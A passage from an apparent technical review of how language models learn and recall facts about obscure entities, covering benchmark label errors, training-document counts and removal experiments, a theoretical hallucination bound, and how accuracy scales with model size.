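Irrera and colleagues found errors in 15 to 17 per cent of facts in the three least popular groups and 10 to 13 per cent in the other four. Their conclusion that accuracy and popularity are independent therefore seems too strong, although the difference is small and even popular facts were often wrong. An earlier estimate for DBpedia as a whole, cited in *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021), was about 12 per cent. Irrera and colleagues audited a 2015 version of DBpedia, so their error rates may not apply to Head-to-Tail, which used a cleaned version from 2022.

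A newer check found no sign that obscure entities have worse data. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, tested whether each fact had the right kind of subject and object. On average across subject categories, 86 per cent of facts passed without a contradiction for 1,000 important topics, 80 per cent for a wider list of 10,000, and 86 per cent for 1,000 random entities. The test would catch an occupation listed as "Baghdad", but it would miss a wrong birthplace if the entry still named a place.

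Li checked only the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers, which number 341 (Li's figure of 557 is the total for all seven tiers). Li corrected 4 answers, rewrote 64 questions and replaced 51, making 119 changes in all. When Li looked for new questions on more varied relations, between a third and almost half of the obscure candidates failed a check against other web sources.

The pass rate depended heavily on the relation. All the answers about where rivers end passed, as did about 95 per cent of founding years, but only half of the screenwriters and a quarter of the company headquarters did. For example, Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos years after it moved to San Jose. These rates are rough because they come from only about 120 checks. PopQA asks about screenwriters but not headquarters.

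Without a similar check of popular entities, Li's results cannot show whether Wikidata is less accurate for tail entities. No published audit appears to compare Wikidata's error rates by entity popularity or to check PopQA's reference answers.

### How label errors change the gap

Suppose 1 per cent of reference answers are wrong for head entities and 5 per cent for tail entities. If a model never gives the same wrong answer as the reference, 1 per cent of its correct answers about head entities and 5 per cent of those about tail entities are marked wrong. The effect on the measured gap between head and tail accuracy depends on the model's true accuracy on each group.

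| What the model knows | True gap | Measured head score | Measured tail score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of head, 20% of tail | 40 points | 59.4% | 19.0% | 40.4 points |
| 60% of both | 0 points | 59.4% | 57.0% | 2.4 points |
| 98% of both | 0 points | 97.0% | 93.1% | 3.9 points |

The first model loses only one point in the tail because it answered few of those questions correctly to begin with. The third appears to have a weakness in the tail but doesn't. Label errors therefore matter little when a model does badly on obscure facts, but become a serious problem as its score approaches 100 per cent.

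Wrong reference answers can also make the gap between head and tail accuracy look smaller than it is. On Head-to-Tail's DBpedia questions, GPT-4 scored 47.6 per cent in the head and 27.3 per cent in the tail. If the 2015 error rates for the most and least popular groups applied, 13 per cent of the head reference answers and 17 per cent of the tail reference answers would be wrong. Dividing each score by the share of valid reference answers would then give 54.7 and 32.9 per cent, widening the gap from 20.3 points to 21.8.

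This calculation may overcorrect. Models train on Wikipedia, the source of DBpedia's facts, so a model may have learned some of the same errors and been marked correct for repeating them.

### What a sound tiered test needs

Every tier should have the same mix of relations, as in Head-to-Tail. If the tail had more questions about countries than the head, successful guesses would raise the tail's score. PopQA limits each relation to about 2,000 questions but doesn't balance relations across levels of popularity, so comparisons within a relation are safer than those across the whole set.

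A test also needs a guessing baseline for each relation in each tier. The simplest baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. If a third of the tail's colour questions have the answer "red", a model that scores 35 per cent on them has shown almost no knowledge. To account for clues in names, researchers could train a simple program on other entities to predict answers from the spelling of their names, then run it on the test questions. The program would have no other information about the test entities, so its score would show how often a model could guess the answer from the name alone.

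People should check a random sample of the reference answers for tail entities by hand, along with a matching sample for head entities. Measuring a 5 per cent error rate to within two percentage points takes about 450 answers per tier. The samples should include questions that models were marked as getting right, because a model can receive credit for repeating an error in the reference answer. The checkers also need to confirm that each question identifies a single entity, and to consult sources other than the one that supplied the answer.

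Marchesin and colleagues found that language models tended to overestimate DBpedia's accuracy, and concluded that the models cannot yet replace people in this work. Checking the marking is not enough either. Sun and colleagues' check of ChatGPT's marking tested only whether it compared replies with the reference answers correctly, so it could miss a wrong reference answer every time.

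## Counting and removing training documents

Models are less accurate on obscure entities even when the questions are sound. Popularity tiers alone cannot confirm that this is because the training data contains less about those entities. Kandpal and colleagues tested this explanation directly by counting the training documents relevant to each question, then training a model without those documents to see which questions it could no longer answer.

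### Counting the documents behind a question

They first labelled the entities in five large text collections with DBpedia Spotlight, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. Processing all 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They could then count the documents that mention two given entities together by counting those on both lists.

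Next, they ran the program on questions and answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question mentioned several entities, they kept the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They then grouped the questions by number of relevant documents on a logarithmic scale (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and calculated each model's accuracy in each group, leaving out groups with fewer than 500 questions.

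Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model tested. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the gain is steady, raising accuracy by 10 points takes 90 more documents for a fact that has 10, and 9,000 more for a fact that has 1,000.

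A document can mention two entities without stating the fact that connects them. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. Of these documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 per cent contained some relevant information, and 40 per cent contained none. A question with 30 such documents may therefore have only about ten that state the answer.

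This doesn't undermine the trend, because dividing every count by three shifts all the groups equally on a logarithmic scale. It would matter if the share of useful documents were much lower for rare facts than for common ones, but a sample of 300 is too small to check that reliably.

The counts also agreed closely between text collections, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. Counts from an open collection can therefore serve as a rough guide to how often facts appear in a model's secret training text. Kandpal and colleagues also conclude that adding more sources of text would do little for rare facts.

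### Why page views are a blunter measure

A simpler measure, the number of documents that mention just one of the two entities, also rises with accuracy across all the questions. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither entity's own count was related to accuracy. Training on thousands of pages about a city won't help a model name the architect of a minor railway station there if hardly any of those pages mention the architect.

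Page views have the same weakness because they rank entities, not facts. Gottesman and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and tested it on PopQA. The number of passages that mention both entities in a fact tracked the model's accuracy better than the passage count or page views of either entity. They found the same for models trained on a wider range of text.

This affects the head more than the tail. An entity that appears in only five documents can appear with anything else in at most five, so nearly all facts about it are rare. A famous entity has both common and rare facts. The gap between head and tail scores therefore probably understates the difference in accuracy between facts that appear often in the training data and facts that hardly appear.

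### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Rare questions might be harder for reasons unrelated to training text. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered. They scored one person's answers against those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

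They suggest two reasons. Questions about rare entities tend to ask for simple facts, and the Wikipedia articles about them are shorter, so the answer is easier to find. The comparison is limited because the people had to understand the question and find the answer in the source text, whereas the models had to remember it. The result is good evidence that questions about rare entities aren't worded more confusingly, but it doesn't show that the facts are equally easy to learn or guess.

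Giving people a closed-book quiz would not settle the matter either, because they have also read less about obscure subjects and would probably do worse on them for the same reason as the models.

### Training a model without the documents

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which was about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

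Deleting the relevant documents made the second model do much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many of them. The two models scored similarly on questions that had few. This supports the view that relevant documents cause models to learn facts.

The deletion experiment provides little evidence about rare facts, because both models did badly on them. If the first model had answered 5 of 100 rare questions correctly, deleting the documents could have lowered its score by at most five points, which is hardly more than chance variation. The experiment therefore can't show whether a few documents have a small effect or none. It also doesn't test whether adding documents would raise a low score on rare facts.

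The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but less training would have lowered those scores too. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30 per cent of C4, would have separated the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training.

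### Smaller changes to the training text

Later experiments have included better controls. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model on several versions of a large body of Persian text. They tested each resulting model in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
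|---|---|---|
| None (the original English model) | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both entities | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Removing unrelated sentences made no real difference, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the other results. Removing the sentences that name both entities took away only about a third of the 20.6 points the model had gained from Persian. Oji and colleagues suspect that it learned the rest from neighbouring sentences. For example, a text may name Dante in one sentence and give his birthplace as Florence in the next. Counting whole documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would catch such cases.

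Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, whose developers published its training text and copies of the model saved during training. They identified facts that the model had just learned, returned to an earlier copy, and repeated the latest stretch of training after replacing documents that mentioned both entities in a fact with unrelated ones. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed at least 30 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the model from learning the facts at all, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed.

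Documents that mention both entities therefore help a model learn a fact, but other documents may help too. For instance, a model might connect two entities through a third. It might also have learned part of the fact from entity pairs in earlier parts of training, which Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged.

None of these removals focused on the tail. Oji and colleagues chose facts with plenty of Persian text to remove, and their typical subject appeared more than 35,000 times. Their English results are more informative about rarity, since an entity can evidently be in the head in one language and in the tail in another. Subjects with ties to Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world were about as frequent in the Persian text as the other subjects, but their median count in the English text was 284, compared with 196,000 for the others. When asked in English, the model trained without the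 subjects' Persian sentences got 21 per cent of the facts about these subjects right, barely above chance, compared with 61 per cent of the facts about the other subjects.

Adding text is a more direct way to study rare facts, because researchers control how often the model sees them. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted paraphrases of four texts while training a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. A program adjusted the number of paraphrases according to how well the model was learning. The model acquired the facts after the program had changed 26 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 6.5 million for each text. This is an estimate for learning the facts robustly, and a model may be able to answer some questions after far less.

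### The bound for facts seen once

Theory can help with facts too rare for these experiments. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a model's errors have a lower limit that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and "I don't know" replies.

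The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone reads 1,000 randomly chosen birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other notice. The chance that the next notice is about somebody new is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. A model that imitates these notices accurately will write about new people equally often. Those people's birthdays aren't in the 1,000 notices, so nearly all the model's guesses about them will be wrong.

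In the version with questions, let *N* be the number of training examples and *s* the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. Let *W* be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

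For birthdays, *W* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third is about 1.5 points. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent, the model's error rate must therefore be at least 18 per cent minus its miscalibration.

The errors that the bound treats as unavoidable concern people missing from the training text, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how common such people are. A model could therefore memorise every birthday it had read, including those it had read only once, and still satisfy the bound. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, could give the mistaken impression that a model cannot learn a fact from one mention, because its abstract describes errors on one-off details as unavoidable.

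The proof relies on several assumptions:

- **The answers follow no pattern.** Each correct answer is a random choice from the possible ones, independent of all the others. This suits birthdays, but not the country of a village with a Polish name.
- **The training text is free of errors and consists of independent samples.** Real web pages contain mistakes and copy each other. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes to increase the number of wrong answers, so the lower limit would still hold.
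- **Test questions come up as often as they do in training.** Famous people therefore count for more in the hallucination rate. A test made up only of tail questions could have a much higher rate than the bound suggests.
- **The model is well calibrated.** Here, this means that the statements to which it gives a fairly high probability make up about the same share of its own output as of the training text. Otherwise *δ* is large and the bound is weak.

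Ordinary training on text tends to make *δ* small, so the bound applies mainly to base models, which have had no further training. Further training that teaches a model to decline questions reduces its errors but makes it less well calibrated in this sense.

Kalai and Vempala also point out that their argument does not explain errors on facts that appear more than once. BLOOM-176B failed on three quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents each, of which perhaps three stated the answer. Most of those failures must have another cause, such as too little capacity to store so many facts.

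Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how many records appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about zero to 50 per cent. The false share rose only half as much, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound. These models can easily jump from one film to another halfway through a record, so the figures don't carry over to large language models.

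One form of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a bound without this weakness. It depends on how often a model makes statements that are absent from its training text. As long as the model makes such statements, more text alone cannot eliminate its errors. The proof assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

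### Following facts through training

LMEnt lets researchers track when a model learns a fact from Wikipedia and whether it later forgets it, which they cannot do with counts for a whole text collection. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters, saved copies every 1,000 steps, and recorded which entities appeared in the training text at each step. At least 97 per cent of the passages they retrieved for an entity mentioned it, whereas the share fell as low as 27 per cent for one search based on names and aliases.

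The LMEnt models correctly answered up to 7.4 per cent of PopQA questions overall, but 66 per cent of those whose two entities often appeared together. The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which had trained on far more text, scored 13.9 per cent overall and 74 per cent on those questions. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rare facts. More text can evidently help in the tail, but the increase here was far larger than the fivefold one from which Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains.

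Frequent mentions also didn't guarantee that the model would retain a fact. When Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 steps, it had learned 8 per cent of the facts in the rarest group, with 1 to 10 joint mentions, and forgotten 5.2 per cent of those with more than 1,000. One reason may be how the text refers to entities. For common facts, the model did slightly better when more of the passages referred to both entities by name instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president". For the rarest facts, the passages named both entities whether or not the model had learned the fact, so wording cannot explain those failures.

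*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a similar approach to compare several model designs trained on Wikipedia. Because a model may learn a fact gradually rather than at a single moment, the paper measures how recall changes with the number of times the fact has appeared in training.

How many times a fact must be mentioned in training text for a model to recall it also depends on the model's size. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 references to academic works. Recall improved along an S-shaped curve as model size and the topic's frequency in training text increased. Together, the two explained 60 per cent of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94 per cent within individual families.

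## Comparing models of different sizes

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but the additional correct answers could be about head, torso or tail entities. If nearly all of them were about head entities, increasing model size would do little to improve accuracy on tail entities. Studies from 2022 and 2023 reached different conclusions, and Li's 2026 benchmark, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, seems at first to contradict the more pessimistic ones.

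### Early results from 2022 and 2023

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues compared ten models on PopQA. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B (6 billion parameters) scored 15 per cent, GPT-Neo 20B 16 per cent and GPT-3 19 per cent. Larger models improved mostly on questions about entities with more than 10,000 page views a month. The researchers concluded that larger models can learn facts about somewhat less popular entities, but that no practical size would let them learn facts about entities far into the tail.

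A gain of four points on 4,000 questions is too large to be chance, and lucky guesses may make it look smaller than it is. If one guess in ten were right, GPT-Neo 6B would have answered 5.6 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing, and GPT-3 would have answered 10 per cent, nearly twice as many. But the two models differed in training text and prompts as well as size. GPT-3's prompt contained no sample questions, whereas GPT-Neo's contained 15.

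Sun and colleagues had a cleaner comparison in Head-to-Tail, with four sizes of LLaMA.

| Accuracy (%) | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0 | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.9 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

The paper emphasises that the 33B model slightly beat the 65B model despite having the same training data. It argues that once a model is large enough, the amount of training text matters more than size. However, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule. From the 7B to the 33B model, accuracy rose in every tier. The tail gained the fewest percentage points, 3.4 against 7.0 in the head, but its relative increase was larger, at 63 per cent against 37 per cent.

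Refusals make the other families harder to compare. Falcon 40B and Falcon 7B scored almost the same in the tail, at 4.9 and 4.8 per cent, but the larger model declined to answer more often. Of the tail questions each model attempted, Falcon 40B got 9.5 per cent right and Falcon 7B got 7.2 per cent.

Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size than Mallen and colleagues, and noted this difference in their findings. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, against the logarithm of model size, using only the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. A straight line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98).

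The line relating accuracy to model size rose slowly, though. To reach strong accuracy on these questions, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (10<sup>15</sup>) according to the paper's introduction, or more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) according to its results section. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so it depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data. The target was also demanding, since one benchmark was the accuracy of people who could see the source text.

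Gottesman and colleagues isolated the effect of size better than any of these comparisons by training models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models were better at learning facts whose two entities often appeared together. This fits the finding on PopQA, but all three models are very small by current standards.

### A calibration on 93 models

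Li fitted a similar line to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions and accuracy averaged equally over the benchmark's seven tiers, the result is

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9% × log<sub>10</sub> *N*.

The fitted line gives about 40 per cent for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56 per cent for 100 billion and 72 per cent for a trillion. Its R² is 0.91, which is high for models with such different makers and training data. However, Li left out some open models that refused an extreme number of questions or that further training had degraded, so the fit doesn't cover models like those.

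Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into groups of weights called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has about 26 billion parameters in total, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Li's line gives 47 per cent for a 26-billion-parameter model and 34 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter one, and Gemma scored 45 per cent.

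Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.67 and active parameters with an R² of 0.41. Li takes this as a sign that models store facts across all their experts. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is partly due to the narrow range of active parameter counts, most of which lie between 10 and 40 billion. In the benchmark's first version, the typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13 per cent larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Total parameters are probably the better predictor of accuracy, but by less than the R² values suggest.

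Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. On many reasoning tests, newer models do much better than older ones of the same size. Under the proposed "densing law", capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, which would add about 1.3 points a month on Li's benchmark. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

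That rules out anything like the densing law for these facts, and Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result from the first version after allowing for differences between developers and model families. Slow progress is still possible, since at the top of the interval models would gain four points a year, about as much as from a 1.8-fold increase in size.

### Estimating a model's size from its score

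Li estimates undisclosed model sizes by using the calibration in reverse. To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

That band doesn't cover the effect of changing the scoring method or the questions. Li first estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reduced this to 1.5 trillion by removing doubtful questions and keeping negative tier scores instead of raising them to zero. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The upper end is especially uncertain because very few open models have a trillion parameters or more.

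Refusals lower the size estimates further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one declined 85 per cent. On Li's line, the 21.5-point drop would imply that Claude Sonnet 4 is about one twenty-second the size of its predecessor, which is hardly plausible.

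With the same weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, a gain as large as a twelvefold increase in size would give. DeepSeek is an extreme case, since the average gain from reasoning across 30 pairs of models was 2.3 points.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

The argument that larger models know more facts is based on the storage each fact needs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing it takes log<sub>2</sub> 500, or about 9 bits. Knowing more history might narrow the range, but a model cannot work out the exact year by reasoning. Li therefore calls such facts incompressible. Better training methods could improve a model's reasoning without increasing the number of founding years it can store.

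Researchers have estimated that models store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Li cites a figure of about 2 from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on synthetic facts, and one of about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. A founding year would therefore take up between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. In general, a model that knows *F* facts of *b* bits each, and stores *s* bits per parameter, must have at least

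*N* = *F* × *b* / *s*

parameters. This is only a minimum. A large model may know few facts because it read little text, saw each fact too rarely or uses its parameters for other things. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

At 9 bits each, the benchmark's 1,400 answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The smallest model in the calibration has more than 20,000 times as many, so even that model could easily store these answers. Small models fail because their limited capacity must also hold grammar, reasoning and millions of other facts, most of which appear more often in the training text.

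### Where the straight line comes from

A limit on how much a model can store doesn't by itself make accuracy rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, because that trend also depends on the questions.

Suppose that a model with *N* parameters learns only the *K* = *cN* most frequent facts during training. The constant *c* depends on how many bits each fact needs and how much of the model is available for facts. The model then correctly answers a question about the *k*-th most frequent fact if *k* is at most *cN*.

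Now suppose that popularity follows a power law and the fact at rank *k* has popularity *C*/*k*<sup>*a*</sup>. Its logarithm is log *C* − *a* log *k*, so tiers that are evenly spaced in log popularity are evenly spaced in log rank too. If *a* is 1 and each tier covers a tenfold range of popularity, the tiers contain ranks 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and so on. A tenfold increase in size multiplies *K* by ten and clears exactly one more tier. With *T* tiers of equal weight,

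accuracy = log<sub>10</sub>(*cN*) / *T*

at each tier boundary, until the model knows everything on the test. This is a straight line in log *N*, and with seven tiers it rises by 14.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. For other values of *a*, a tenfold increase clears *a* tiers. Smith and colleagues estimate *a* at 1.23 for a list of about 65,000 scholarly topics, which would still be roughly one tier.

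The line no longer appears if the questions come from a different source. The table shows five imaginary models and a world of ten million facts, divided into seven tiers as above.

| Facts the model stores | Score with equal numbers of questions from each tier | Score with questions drawn at random from all facts | Score with questions from the last tier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.01% | 0% |
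| 10,000 | 57% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 10% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the test has equal numbers of questions from each tier, accuracy rises by 14 points with every tenfold increase in model size. If the questions are chosen at random, accuracy is proportional to size, and most models score very low because nearly all facts are obscure. If the questions come only from the last tier, size seems to make no difference until the largest model, which answers everything correctly. Each row describes one model with one set of facts, so these differences come from the choice of questions.

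The logarithm behind the straight line comes from giving each tier equal weight. Li mistakenly attributes the line to the power law, arguing that the number of facts above a popularity cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. Under a power law, the number of facts more popular than *f* is (*C*/*f*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is another power law.

Li's tiers are also not evenly spaced in popularity, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. The five reference models with known sizes have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, so each is on average almost seven times the size of the last. If other models correctly answered the same questions as reference models of their size, their scores would rise by one tier, or 14.3 points, with each step. That is about 17 points for a tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 15.9 that Li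 measured.

The choice of reference models therefore largely determines both the line and its slope. Li refitted the line without each reference model in turn and found that the fit held up, but the questions stayed in the tiers set using those models. The more informative result is that models from many other developers lie close to the line. Their sizes were a good guide to which of these questions they would get right, which was not guaranteed.

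The gains within each tier show how much the overall slope depends on the mix of questions.

| Tier | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

The gains on the seven tiers average 15.9 points per tenfold increase in model size, which is the slope for the whole benchmark. A benchmark of only T3 to T5 would have shown a gain of 26.5 points, and one of only T6 and T7 a gain of 5. The easiest tier has little room for improvement because even small models do well on it, and the hardest is still too hard for nearly all the open models.

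### How far the early and later results conflict

The early gains in tail accuracy look similar to Li's when measured per tenfold increase in model size. The rise from 15 to 19 per cent in the PopQA test works out to 2.7 points per tenfold increase, if the version of GPT-3 tested had about 175 billion parameters, the usual estimate for the largest GPT-3 model. LLaMA's tail accuracy on Head-to-Tail rose by 3.4 points per tenfold increase between 7B and 65B. Both figures fall between Li's 2.2 points for T7 and 7.7 for T6.

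The tie between LLaMA 33B and 65B doesn't conflict much with Li's line either. The line implies a gain of about five points from doubling a model's size, but more than a quarter of the models in the calibration are further from the line than that. We should therefore expect some pairs in which the larger model does no better.

The range of sizes matters more. Apart from GPT-3, the PopQA models had at most 20 billion parameters. In Li's tests on T5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3 per cent, Gemma 3 27B scored 15 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 84 per cent with reasoning. Had Li stopped at models of around 20 billion parameters, increasing size would have seemed to barely improve accuracy on T5.

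The S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to references from academic works has the same property. Its slope is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the quality of recall from 0 to 1. When *q* is 0.05, a small increase in log size raises *q* only about a fifth as much as it does when *q* is 0.5. Extrapolating from the nearly flat bottom of such a curve is therefore a poor way to predict the accuracy of much larger models. If accuracy on rare facts in Natural Questions follows a similar curve, the estimate of a quadrillion parameters by Kandpal and colleagues could be far too high for moderate accuracy and, because the curve flattens again at the top, too low for near-perfect accuracy.

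The studies also define the tail differently. PopQA and Head-to-Tail use popularity, so larger models don't necessarily do better on it. Li's hard tiers contain questions that smaller reference models got wrong, so part of the gain with size comes from how the questions were selected. The gains show that larger models know facts that smaller ones don't, but those facts may be about fairly popular entities.

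Mallen and colleagues predicted that models of practical size would not get far into the tail. The largest model in Li's calibration is about nine times the commonly cited size of GPT-3. Li's results suggest that the prediction was too pessimistic, but they cannot refute it because Li did not define the tail by popularity. Running the newest open models on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, with a guessing baseline for each relation, would test the prediction directly.

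Such a test would still not show how much of any gain was due to size. Developers often train larger models on more text, so a calibration on released models mixes the effects of size and training text. The lack of a clear gain over time suggests that more text alone does little for a model of fixed size, provided that newer models were trained on more. However, OLMo 2 got more rare facts right than the model of the same size that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia alone. The two results are compatible if extra text helps a model until it is near its capacity, and after that helps only larger models.

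## Tests that separate stored facts from facts a model can recall

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but their accuracy does not show whether they store more facts or recall them better. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions each, to measure storage and recall separately. They attribute most of the strongest models' errors to failures of recall. If that is also true of tail entities in general, low accuracy on those entities is a poor measure of what a model has stored.

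### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Calderon and colleagues took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that link two entities, write questions about them, and check with Google Search that each question had only one answer. They dropped a fact if any of its questions failed the check. They also inspected 237 facts by hand, each because four leading models had all failed the same question about it, and removed 43.

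In WikiProfile's format, the ten questions about Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk club would be:

| Questions | What the model sees | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| One completion | Wikipedia's text about Oasis, cut off just before the name of the venue | Encoding |
| One question in context | The same text, followed by a question about where the first gig was | Encoding |
| Two direct questions | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" in two phrasings, without the text | Recall |
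| Two reverse questions | "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" in two phrasings, without the text | Recall |
| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four possible answers | Recognition |

A model answers each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the model passes the question when *c*/(*c* + *i*) is above 0.5. Vague or partly correct answers count as neither.

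A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues chose different rules because, they argue, a single success in the original context is enough to show that a fact is stored, but a model that knows a fact should be able to state it however someone asks.

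They turn off reasoning, which they call thinking, for the encoding questions so that a model cannot work out an answer it has not stored. They ask the recall questions both with and without reasoning. They use the results to place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
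| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last profile covers educated guesses. For example, a model that has not stored the venue of Oasis's first gig might guess the Boardwalk because it recalls that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

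GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. GPT-5 encoded but could not directly recall 34 per cent of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 per cent. Reasoning reduced these figures to 12 and 11 per cent.

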